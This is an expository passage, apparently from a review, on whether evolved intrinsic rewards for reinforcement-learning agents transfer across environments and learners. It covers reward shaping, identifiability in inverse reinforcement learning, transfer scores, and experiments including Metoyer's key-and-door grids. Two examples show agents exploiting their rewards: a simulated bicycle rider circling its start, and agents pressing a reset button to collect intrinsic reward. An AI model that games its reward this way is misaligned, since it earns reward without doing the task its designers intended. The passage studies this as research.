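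A single target world can make a general drive look worse than a fitted one. On poor soil, the fitted drive does best. Cleaning still helps the pair there, but A and C give a reward of only 0.5 per apple, which is too small to keep their agents cleaning, while B's agent carries on. With a reward of 1 per apple, the cleaner would value its companion's apples as much as its own and would clean exactly when the pair gained from it. Selection in the home world could not favour 1 over 0.5, because any reward above 0.3 per apple leads to the same behaviour there.

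A more varied home world would help distinguish the two drives, but perhaps not much. Suppose an agent gets 100 chances to clean in its lifetime, the soil is dead in one life out of ten, and learners notice this at once. Drive A adds 0.9 × 140 = 126 points to fitness on average. Drive B adds 120, because it loses 60 points in each life with dead soil. The outer search would have to detect a difference of about 5% between noisy lifetimes.

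Because of delay, an outer search may well select drive B, which rewards the action, over drive A, which rewards what the action does for others. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 51 steps late counts for 0.599 of its value. If the companion eats the apples that long after the cleaning, drive A's reward is worth slightly less than the 0.6 that the cleaner gives up immediately, so its agent has no reason to clean even in its home world. Drive B gives its reward at once. The problem is realistic, since inequity aversion lost its benefit when Hughes and colleagues delayed it.

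### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Researchers have studied this kind of ambiguity since the 1990s, partly because they often add extra reward to guide a learner, a practice known as *reward shaping*. In a lecture, Klassen (2016) describes how shaping went badly wrong for an agent riding a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

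Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change in potential when the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, moving from a potential of 3 to a potential of 6 earns 3 points and moving back loses 3, so the round trip earns nothing. In the general case, adding F lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same.

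This holds in every environment, as long as the agent receives F according to where it actually goes. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to a reward other than shaping of this form or rescaling by a positive number may lead to a worse policy in some environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by describing every transformation that preserves the optimal policies within a given task.

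Two drives that differ only by F are therefore equivalent for an agent that learns perfectly, but not necessarily for one with a limited lifetime. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values are initialized from the potential. Shaping thus gives the agent a head start in learning, which raises its fitness if the potential is a good one.

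This tends to favour fitted drives. As Klassen notes, learning becomes easy if Φ(s) equals the optimal value of s, meaning the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. But those values are specific to one world, high near its food and low far away. An outer search that favours fast learning will therefore favour drives that encode them, if the drives' inputs allow it. In a target world with the food somewhere else, the same potential misleads new agents at first. It doesn't change which policy is best in that world, but the agents may not live long enough to find it.

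Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe Ng and colleagues' guarantee as applying to a single agent. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Even if shaping leaves each agent's best response to the others unchanged, it can affect which of several stable arrangements the group settles into, and so, for example, who ends up cleaning the river.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

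*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer the reward function of an agent, usually called the expert, from its behaviour. Research in this field has established how much behaviour in one world can reveal about a reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

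Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open. They assume an expert that chooses at random but favours better actions, in a precise mathematical way. This makes its behaviour more informative, since the probability of each action shows how good it is. Even so, any reward of the following form explains the expert's policy perfectly:

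r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert chooses action a in state s, and λ measures how random its choices are. The function v can be anything. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 numbers and leaves the other 100 free.

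The two terms with v are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the places where each action leads in the home world. Fu and colleagues explain why this averaging causes trouble when the dynamics change. Suppose the inferred reward gives a bonus for turning left because left used to lead somewhere valuable. If left now leads to a wall, the bonus remains. It was harmless shaping under the old dynamics but is arbitrary under the new ones. Drive B has the same defect, since it rewards an action whose consequences have changed.

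Fu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small maze. The expert had to go left around a wall to reach its goal, but in the test maze the way around was on the right. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged new agents to take the old, blocked path. The state-only reward inferred with their method reliably brought new agents to the goal.

In their theory, such a *state-only* reward equals the true reward, up to a constant, and works under any dynamics if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, the inferred reward must reproduce the expert's policy exactly, and the dynamics must link all the states, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. Fu and colleagues also prove that when the true reward is state-only, any reward that works under all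 dynamics must be state-only too.

Cao and colleagues found a gap in these conditions. All the states can be linked in a world where the agent has only one action, but its behavior there reveals nothing about its reward. They proved a corrected version for worlds without chance, and for worlds with chance where the agent has enough different actions.

A drive that rewards states instead of actions can still be fitted. A drive that rewards a clean river depends only on the state, but it keeps giving reward when the soil is dead, so it is as fitted as B. The theorem rules it out because its policy would differ from the expert's in some action probabilities, even in its home environment. An outer search doesn't compare action probabilities, so the drive scores well if it gets the river clean and the apples grown.

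### What a second world can reveal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide the ambiguity into a harmless part and a part that experiments can remove. They call two rewards equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. For rewards that depend only on the state, this happens exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, a difference as harmless as the choice between dollars and cents. All other ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few environments.

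One example is an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square, x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one arrangement the agent's behavior shows that it values y somewhat, and in another it gives up an x 11 steps away for a y 4 steps away.

An experimenter who can set the dynamics at will needs very few environments. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

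1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two states in each pair. The winners go on to the next round until only the best state is left. A similar contest finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the value of the state.

Each environment can test many states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the two contests take about seven environments each and the gambles another seven, so about 21 are enough. A real experimenter usually has less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only move walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best estimate was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

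Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can recover the reward of their kind of expert, up to a constant, from two worlds that share their states, actions and reward but differ sufficiently in their dynamics or in the expert's discount factor. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether the worlds differ sufficiently. The test combines the two worlds' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of independent rows, is 2n − 1. In randomly generated worlds with 18 states, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. Two copies of a 100-square grid also passed the test when the agent's moves went astray 20% of the time in one and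 40% in the other.

Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of worlds is enough when the state includes something the agent cannot affect, like the weather. An agent that received a point whenever the sun shone would behave exactly like one that didn't, so no observer could tell the two apart.

The same can happen with a social drive. If a companion ignores the agent and finds its own food, a drive can reward the agent by any amount for the companion's meals without changing what the agent does, so selection can't shape that part of the drive. The reward affects the agent's behavior only when the agent moves to a world where it can feed or starve its companion.

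A reward can transfer without being fully known. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward inferred from experts in two worlds transfers to a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra square. The reward remained ambiguous however many experts they observed, but any reward that fitted four experts, each in a different wind pattern, also produced the best policy under other wind patterns. The result has the same form as the definition of a general drive, since both are limited to success across a particular set of changes.

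Later work allows a margin of error instead of requiring exact recovery. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies rewards whose best policy stays close to the true optimum under every dynamics in a chosen set. If the experts are not optimal, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on their mistakes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose to watch next the dynamics that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, and their method needed far fewer demonstrations in experiments.

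### Why these theorems apply only in part

An experimenter can read every weight of an evolved drive directly, whereas an observer watching an expert has to guess the reward from the behaviour. But the experimenter still doesn't know which of the drive's features selection depended on. Drive A and drive B look completely different when written out, yet a search in the home environment could have returned either of them.

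The negative results still apply, at least to agents that learn well. In a given world, fitness depends only on what the agents do, so two drives that lead to the same policy have the same fitness. If perfect observation of a policy cannot distinguish two drives, an outer search based on fitness cannot distinguish them either.

The positive results of Cao and colleagues don't carry over to an outer search, because they require an optimal or nearly optimal expert and use the whole policy, which in the 100-state example means 300 numbers per world. An outer search receives one noisy number for a whole lifetime, and often averages even that over several worlds. Drives that lead to different policies will tie if those policies are equally successful. Adding a second world to the search may therefore do much less to tell drives apart than the theorems suggest.

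Drives that would serve a perfect learner equally well can differ for an imperfect one, since shaping can raise the fitness of an agent that learns slowly. But selection then favours drives that suit the learner and the world at hand. There may also be no true reward to recover, since the best drive depends on the agent, as it did for the worm-hunter.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses a model that is closer to an outer search. It starts from the fact that designers often write a reward, look at what it does in a training environment, and adjust it until the behaviour is good. Such a reward is evidence about what the designer wants only in the environments they tried. A new environment may offer options that training did not, and two rewards that had identical results in training may then lead to different behaviour. Training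 also fixes the exchange rate between two goods only as precisely as the choices in training require, which is why any rate above 0.3 per apple was good enough beside the original river.

Limiting what a drive can express reduces the number of ties. Rolland and colleagues show this for rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features. In a 400-state model of a firm's investments, two worlds were not enough to determine an unrestricted reward, but they were enough to determine it exactly when it had to be a weighted sum of three features. Wang and colleagues' reward networks had only 14 numbers each, which may have helped in a similar way. However, a small drive is only as general as its inputs allow. If the only input is a count of cleaning actions, every drive the search can find will be some version of B.

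### The transfer score

The transfer score puts results from different target worlds on a common scale. As a formula, it is:

transfer score = (fitness with the drive − baseline) / (fitness with a reference reward − baseline)

All three fitness values come from new agents trained in the target world. A score of 0 means the transplanted drive matched the baseline, 1 means it matched the reference, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline.

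The river example shows how the score can mislead. Suppose that in the target world, cleaning one bank grows 2 apples and cleaning the other grows none, and the cleaner gets 50 chances on each. An agent with extrinsic reward alone never cleans, so the baseline is an added fitness of 0. The reference agent's reward values its companion's apples as much as its own. It cleans only the productive bank and adds 50 × 1.4 = 70 points. An agent with drive A does the same and scores 1. An agent with drive B cleans both banks and adds 70 − 50 × 0.6 = 40 points, for a score of 0.57. All of B's gain comes from the bank that works like its home world, although the score could be mistaken for evidence of partial generality.

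If the soil is dead on both banks, the score is undefined. The best policy is never to clean, and the baseline agent already follows it, so the denominator is zero. But this world separates A from B most clearly, so the experimenter should report the raw loss there instead. For B, that loss is 60 points over 100 chances.

A small gap between baseline and reference causes a similar problem. In Sequeira and colleagues' worlds, the best social drive beat the extrinsic reward by 6,385.7 points with one food source and by 340.8 with two. Losing 100 points would lower a transfer score by less than 0.02 in the first world and by 0.29 in the second.

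The choice of reference changes what the score means:

- If the reference is a drive from a new search in the target world, the score shows how much the transplant loses to a native drive. A poor search makes the transplant look good.
- If the reference pays every agent the group's total extrinsic reward, it is simple to reproduce, but a drive that suits a limited learner better may score above 1.
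- If the reference is the fitness of the best possible policy, the score has a firm ceiling. But it may be out of reach for the learner whatever its drive, and the score then blames the drive for the learner's limits.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the true reward usually serves as the ceiling. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. They reject comparing the reward functions directly, because two rewards that differ in only a few places can lead to very different behaviour.

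In another experiment, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. In the altered body, new agents trained on the true reward scored 315.5, new agents trained on the inferred state-only reward scored 130.3, and a policy imitating the original robot scored −58.8. The transfer score is 0.51 with the imitated policy as the baseline and the true reward as the reference. In a study of evolved drives, the true reward would normally be the baseline because it defines the task, and by that standard the inferred reward scored lower than training with no evolved drive.

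## Moving the drive to a new environment

Fu and colleagues moved their inferred reward into a robot with two damaged legs and trained new agents with it there, so any success had to come from the reward. Many other experiments are called transfer, but they often carry over something else, such as a trained policy. The few that transplant a drive use ones that reward novelty, progress on a task or the handling of objects, and none of these drives concerns other agents. These experiments can show how the test works and what tends to go wrong, but a social drive might transfer better or worse.

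### Four things called transfer

| What moves | What stays fixed | What is new in the target world |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | The reward function with all its constants | The policy, learned from scratch |
| The ingredients of a reward | The list of signals that the reward combines | The weight of each signal, and the policy |
| A policy | The trained behaviour | At most a controller that chooses among policies |
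| A learning rule | The procedure that turns experience into changes in the policy | The policy, and usually the reward too |

The Hungry-Thirsty world can illustrate all four kinds of transfer. To transplant the drive, an experimenter could take the best one to a larger grid, keep its four numbers, and let new agents learn there. To move only the ingredients, the experimenter would keep the inputs, hunger and thirst, and search for four new numbers. To move a policy, the experimenter would send an agent that has already learned the way from the food to the water. To move the learning rule, the experimenter would keep the formula that updates the agent's table and use whatever reward the larger grid provides.

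Only moving the evolved drive unchanged into the new environment tests the drive itself. If a new search sets the weights, it fits them to the new environment, and the balance between the signals may not depend on the original environment at all. That balance can matter a great deal. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, performance peaked sharply at one particular penalty for thirst. Transferring a policy also transfers skills, which can help even where the reward used to learn them would be useless. Transferring a learning rule can make agents better at pursuing any reward, but it doesn't make one outcome more rewarding than another.

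### Policies that move without their rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolved reward functions together with the policies that learned from them. One language model selects which rewards to vary and in what direction, and another writes the code. Each new reward trains a new policy. The system then scores every policy under every reward in the population, and keeps a reward only if the policy trained on it scores highest on it and beats random behaviour. One of the environments is a card table with a deck, a hand and nine possible actions, but no goal, so everything the agents learn there comes from the evolved rewards.

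To test whether the surviving policies were useful beyond the evolved rewards, Bolouri and colleagues used ten new card tasks they had written before evolution began. They froze 15 of the policies and trained a controller to switch between them on each task. After 10,000 episodes, the controller had a win rate of 61.7% against policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The win rate was 53.3% when the 15 policies came from a simpler search without the model that plans the variations.

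In this test, the controller learns from the new task's reward and chooses among frozen policies, while the cards and actions stay the same. The evolved rewards aren't used. So the result shows that the evolved rewards had produced a useful set of skills, but not that any of those rewards would help a new agent learn. Bolouri and colleagues also measure "transferability", or how well a policy trained on one evolved reward scores on another, which is also a property of the policy.

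In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model writes formulas that combine four scores. Another language model trains on each formula as an agent in a text-based world, and its success on validation tasks becomes the reward that trains the formula writer. This method can be mistaken for a transplant because it freezes a reward and trains a new policy on it.

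One score, g1, is 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 otherwise. The other three, g2 to g4, rate the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, by checking whether each action matches the purpose the agent declared for it. The search found this formula, for example:

reward = g1 + (g2 × g3 / 2) − g4 / 3

An agent that completes the task with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 gets 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

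The hardest test used ALFWorld, a household described in text, with six types of task. The search and the final training used four types, and the other two were held out for testing. Agents trained on a single formula found by the search succeeded in 65.0% of the held-out tasks, compared with 29.7% for agents rewarded only for success.

After the search, Cheng and colleagues discarded its policies and trained a new one with the frozen formula, as in a transplant. But they trained the new policy on the same four types of task, then tested it on the other two without further training. Because no agent learned a held-out task from the frozen reward, the 65.0% measures how widely the agent's skills apply.

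When agents trained on all six ALFWorld task types, using a plain average of the four scores as the reward raised their success on unfamiliar instances from 71.1% to 85.4%. When two types were held out of training, agents trained with the average succeeded on only 30.5% of those tasks, hardly better than with the reward for success. The same average might still work well for training directly on the held-out types, and Cheng and colleagues could have tested this. They could also have run a larger test in ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks in text, where they used the same four scores. They ran a separate search there, but they could have trained the new agents with an unchanged formula from ALFWorld.

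### The same signals with new weights

Sequeira and Melo studied turn-taking between two foragers in 2011 and later worked on drives for agents that hunt alone. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) used genetic programming to search for such drives, as Niekum had. The agents had limited perception and hunted prey on small grids, and fitness was the number of prey they caught.

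The researchers extracted five signals from the most successful rewards. One estimates an action's extrinsic reward, another estimates its long-term value, and a third compares the action with the best one available. The other two measure how predictable the next state is and how familiar the current state has become.

The target worlds were based on Pac-Man and were much larger and more complex than the grids. The reward there was a weighted sum of the five signals, and the researchers sampled many sets of weights to find a good one. The best combinations guided the agents better than the extrinsic reward did.

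This is good evidence that the signals are useful ingredients, but the comparison favoured them. One of the five signals estimates the extrinsic reward, so a sum that gives the other four zero weight is close to the plain extrinsic reward. A thorough search over weights should therefore do at least about as well as that reward, even if the other four signals are worthless. The important questions are how much better it does and whether five signals that had not evolved would have done as well with the same tuning.

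It is also unsurprising that the signals could be computed in Pac-Man, since, as Sequeira and colleagues point out, they rely on information that most reinforcement learning algorithms already use. A drive made of such signals can run in almost any environment, unlike a drive that refers to a specific feature such as a river, which the environment would have to contain.

Sequeira and colleagues then compared the signals with *appraisal theories*, which hold that human emotions arise when people evaluate their situation, for example by judging how new or pleasant it is and whether they can cope with it. The researchers found correspondences between these judgements and the evolved signals. The match is interesting because the search did not use these theories. But the researchers made the match themselves after seeing the signals, and some of the categories are broad enough to fit many quantities.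 The theories also include a social dimension, and none of the five signals takes another agent as its input.

### Curiosity programs

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) moved whole reward programs between very different environments. Each program reads the agent's experience and produces a reward at every step. The search that generated these programs could combine up to seven modules in each, including neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance.

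A curiosity method that people had already designed, random network distillation, shows what such a program can do:

1. Create two neural networks with random weights. Each turns the agent's current observation into a list of 32 numbers.
2. Reward the agent by the distance between the two lists.
3. Adjust the second network a little so that its list comes closer to the first network's, and leave the first network alone.

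The reward is small in places the agent has visited often, because the second network has learned to imitate the first there, and large in new places, where the two still disagree. The second network keeps changing during the agent's life, but the program's rule for changing it stays the same, and every new agent starts with new random networks. The program is therefore a drive that uses the agent's history as input.

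Alet and colleagues left some parts of their programs open so that the programs could work in different worlds. A program uses one kind of network when observations are images and another when they are short lists of numbers, and its measure of error depends on whether actions are separate choices or continuous movements. The program is therefore only partly unchanged between worlds, since its text stays the same while the function it computes differs. A drive with a fixed list of inputs, like the 2019 reward networks, can't adapt in this way, so it can't run in a game with six players unless someone alters it.

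Testing tens of thousands of programs in the slowest environments would have taken decades of computing time, so the researchers tried many programs in faster environments and only the most promising ones in the slower ones. The search found two programs that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed before. These matched or beat published human designs in navigating a grid from images, swinging up a jointed pendulum, landing a spacecraft, and controlling two simulated robots. The agents always learned with PPO, a widely used method for training neural-network policies, so the results are evidence about transfer across environments, not across learning algorithms.

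The range of worlds is impressive, but any world used to eliminate candidates during the search counts as part of the home world, whatever its role in the final comparison. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove programs that would have worked well in complex environments. They accept this because a program that fails in simple environments is by definition less general. Because the filter selects for programs that work in several worlds, their success in those worlds is partly a result of the selection.

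Curiosity programs could serve as a control for social drives, since curiosity may help in both Cleanup and Harvest. If a social drive evolved in Cleanup helps new players in Harvest, an experimenter could train another group in Harvest with a curiosity program and see whether curiosity helps as much.

### A frozen drive on a held-out task

Chase Metoyer ran the full test in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The candidate drives contain four *needs*, each tied to an event: seeing a view for the first time in an episode, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling (mostly opening) a door or box.

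A need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. At each step it grows by a refill rate, and it falls by a set amount, its relief, when its event happens. Each need also has a weight w. The reward is the fall in the weighted total of the squared needs:

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

reward = V before the step − V after the step

The search sets a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each of the four needs, twelve numbers in all. In the drive that later transferred best, the need to pick things up has a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup lowers this need from 0.5 to 0, its minimum, and earns 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. Later pickups in the episode earn nothing. The first drop earns 0.24 and the first toggle earns 0.10, and those needs don't refill either. Only the need for new views refills, taking about 258 steps to go from empty to full.

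An agent can't collect this reward endlessly by picking up and dropping the same key. Ignoring discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to V at the start minus V at the end. For this drive, V starts at 0.64 and can't fall below zero, so the total reward is at most 0.64.

Metoyer ran two searches with 120 candidates each, one random and one using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates its samples where earlier candidates did well. For each candidate, Metoyer trained three new PPO agents on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, for about 2 million steps per agent. Both tasks involve picking up a key and opening a door. Fitness was the area under the learning curve, meaning the agent's average success rate over all of its training. Metoyer then trained ten more agents per task for each of three finalists from each search, and the best finalist from each search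 became that search's frozen drive. The searches took 1,440 training runs and the finalists another 120, for a total of 1,560.

In the extra runs, all three evolved finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, while all three random-search finalists scored higher. Three agents per task had evidently been too few to rank the best candidates reliably.

Before any search began, Metoyer *pre-registered* the study in a public, timestamped record that fixed the code, the rule for choosing the winners, and every comparison in the final test. By then, Metoyer had also chosen the target world, using a rule that rejected tasks too easy or too hard for agents without a searched drive. A version of KeyCorridor was the only one of the four possible targets to pass, and it passed narrowly. Choosing the target in advance prevented anyone from picking a flattering one after seeing how the drives behaved.

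KeyCorridor has several closed doors. The agent has to open the door to a side room, find a key there, and then open a locked door to reach its target. Metoyer trained 20 agents from scratch with each reward on each task. The table gives the average areas.

| Reward during training | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey (home) | UnlockPickup (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
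| Task reward + novelty | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Task reward + random-search drive | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Task reward + evolved drive | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Task reward + hand-designed reward | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The evolved drive and the random-search drive both helped a great deal on a task that was not used to select them. With the task reward as the baseline and the hand-designed reward as the reference, the evolved drive's transfer score is (0.457 − 0.004) / (0.768 − 0.004) = 0.59. The score is 0.38 for the random-search drive and 0.08 for novelty.

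These scores depend heavily on the reference, a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand in an earlier study. In KeyCorridor, it responds only to the events that matter there, counting a pickup only if the object is a key and a door only if it is the one that was locked at the start. The searched drives were therefore compared with a reward that contained part of the solution. A new search in KeyCorridor with the four generic events might produce a weaker reference, which would raise the scores. In UnlockPickup, the hand-designed reward also used generic events, and it did so badly that the same formula would give the evolved drive a score of 4.9.

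The transfer score also depends on how fitness is measured. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training. All 20 agents with the hand-designed reward solved KeyCorridor, but only 4 of the 20 with the evolved drive did, and none with the task reward alone. If fitness is measured by solved runs, the transfer score is 0.20 instead of 0.59. Most agents with the evolved drive learned to succeed at least some of the time.

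Metoyer suggests that it went no further because the drive rewards only one toggle per episode, and in KeyCorridor the agent may collect that reward at an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. The hand-designed reward keeps attracting the agent until the locked door opens. If this is right, rewarding an agent for opening doors is general enough to work in both environments, but stopping after one door suits only tasks with a single door that matters. The explanation hasn't been tested, because the records don't show which doors the agents opened and the two rewards differ both in what they respond to and in whether the need to open doors returns after it is met.

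The comparison between the two searched drives is more informative about the test itself. On the home tasks, the random-search drive was slightly ahead in DoorKey and the evolved drive in UnlockPickup, but chance could easily explain both margins. In KeyCorridor the evolved drive led by 0.159, far more than chance would explain. The drives are quite different. The first pickup earns 0.158 from one and about 0.01 from the other, and the first drop earns a substantial reward from one and a tiny penalty from the other. They reward the first toggle almost equally.

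This is a real case of the problem in the hypothetical example of the two cleaners by the river. Two drives had about the same fitness in their home world, but new agents trained with them in another environment performed differently. The comparison covers only one pair of drives and one target environment, and a different target might have reversed their ranking.

### A reset button that the search had never seen

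Metoyer also transplanted the evolved drive into a copy of DoorKey with one change. An action that normally does nothing instead set all four needs to zero.

Since the drive rewards any fall in V, pressing this button on the first step earns 0.64, as much as the agent could collect in a whole episode of exploring and handling objects. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles then stay empty, so the agent gets no more intrinsic reward from the key and the door until the next episode. Metoyer therefore predicted that learning would collapse, and registered the prediction in advance.

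The average area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Intrinsic reward rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. Late in training, the agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. But a few presses were enough to remove the guidance that had made the drive useful.

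Agents with the task reward alone averaged 0.286 in ordinary DoorKey, and the button can't affect them because they have no needs to reset. With that average as the baseline and the drive's result without the button as the reference, the transfer score is about −0.28. The comparison is rough because the agents came from different sets of runs, but the agents with the drive would evidently have done better without it. The search couldn't reject drives with this weakness because no agent encountered such a button during selection.

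### How much variety the home world needs

Metoyer recommends selecting drives on tasks that differ in structure and include any exploits the designer can foresee, rather than on two tasks that share the same key-and-door sequence. The best evidence on how variety affects transfer comes from searches for learning rules.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for an update rule to replace hand-written ones such as Q-learning's. The rule is a neural network. It receives the reward, the discount factor, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability of the chosen action, and some of the agent's predictions. From these it computes how to adjust the policy and what the agent should predict next time. The search also determined what the predictions mean, and they came to resemble estimates of future reward.

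Oh and colleagues trained the rule in three kinds of toy world, with five variations of each: grids with objects in fixed places, grids with objects in random places, and chains of states where the first action determines a reward at the end. They designed these worlds around basic difficulties such as delayed and noisy reward. The rule beat a standard human-designed algorithm on most of them. New agents then used the rule to learn Atari video games, which look nothing like the toy worlds, and it was competitive with human-designed algorithms on a number of these games.

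Part of the reason is that the rule never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so it can't memorize where anything is. Singh and colleagues had restricted their drives similarly by leaving out the agent's position. The researchers still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for each new environment, as with any other algorithm, so the rule was not completely frozen. A fair comparison therefore needs an equally well-tuned competitor.

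In a larger project, Google DeepMind trained a rule called Disco57 in a more demanding environment, a standard set of Atari games, and tested it on two collections of games it had not encountered, ProcGen and DMLab-30. In a commentary on this work, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, Lehman (2025) reports that the discovered algorithm performed better as the number of distinct training environments increased.

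The same may be true of drives, but transfer is harder for a drive than for a learning rule. A learning rule has to be good at raising whatever reward the new world supplies, while a drive has to reward the right things there. More worlds will help only if they break the correlations that a fitted drive relies on. A drive that stops rewarding doors after the first could still evolve across a hundred grids if each had only one important door. For a social drive, the worlds would have to vary not just the map but how one agent's actions affect another, as the soils did beside the river.

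Training on more environments also leaves fewer for testing. After testing Disco57, Google DeepMind added ProcGen to the training set for a second rule, Disco103, so good results on ProcGen no longer showed that the rule worked on unfamiliar games. A researcher who had only Cleanup and Harvest would probably find a more general drive than either of the 2019 networks by using both games in the search, but would have no game left in which to test it.

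## Moving the drive to a new learner

A drive can pass a test in a new environment because it suits the learner, which the experimenter did not change. All the agents in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* learned with PPO, as did those that used the curiosity programs of Alet and colleagues. A drive that makes up for a weakness of PPO may help PPO agents in many worlds but do nothing for another kind of agent. An experimenter can check this by changing the learner and keeping the world the same. Few have done so, and they tested only the drives of agents that live alone.

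### Drives that make up for a weakness

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how the value of a drive depends on the agent's limits. They used the world of three corridors and a worm, but let the bird see the worm. The bird planned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. From some squares, it had to look 8 steps ahead to find a way to eat the worm. A bird that looked fewer steps ahead saw no difference between its options there, so it moved at random.

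For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently. At depth 0 the drive made no difference, because the bird did no planning. At depths 8 and 9, no drive improved on the plain reward for eating. In between, the drive helped a great deal, and some birds with the best drive did at least as well as birds that had only the plain reward but planned two steps further ahead.

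They also retested the bird that cannot see the worm and plans with a faulty model, using longer runs of 200,000 steps. It again ate almost nothing with the plain reward, but ate 0.0745 worms per step with the best drive. A bird that kept track of the places it had already checked ate 0.1153 worms per step with no special drive. So the drive made up about 65% of the difference between the forgetful bird and the one with a memory.

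This drive could even harm the bird with a memory. The drive puts most of its weight on novelty, so the bird might try new actions when it already knows where the worm must be. For an agent without limits, Sorg and colleagues expect no drive to beat the task reward, so the transfer score would be undefined.

The same article includes a small transplant between two worlds. In the Dark Room world, the short route to the food goes through an unlit room of two squares that the agent can't tell apart. The agent's model ignores how the agent got in, so the agent expects to sometimes come out on the other side, and it keeps entering and leaving on the same side. In the Windy world, a fan on the short route blows the agent away from the worm. The model ignores any effect the worm's position has on the agent's movement, so the agent keeps trying to push through. In both worlds, the agent would do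 better to take the long route.

The best drive in each world combined a reward for eating, a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried, and a large penalty for situations where its model predicted badly. Sorg and colleagues then tried each drive in the other world. The table gives the food eaten per step.

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best drive for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
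| Best drive for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Near-optimal agent, for comparison | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the native drive as the reference, the transfer score is 0.95 for the move from Dark Room to Windy and 1.00 for the move back. Both scores are high, so the drive is general across these two worlds, but it is probably quite specific to the learner. The agent had the same kind of faulty model in both worlds, and each world was built to expose a fault in it. An agent with a correct model would have almost no errors to avoid, and a Q-learning agent has no model, so the penalty would have no input.

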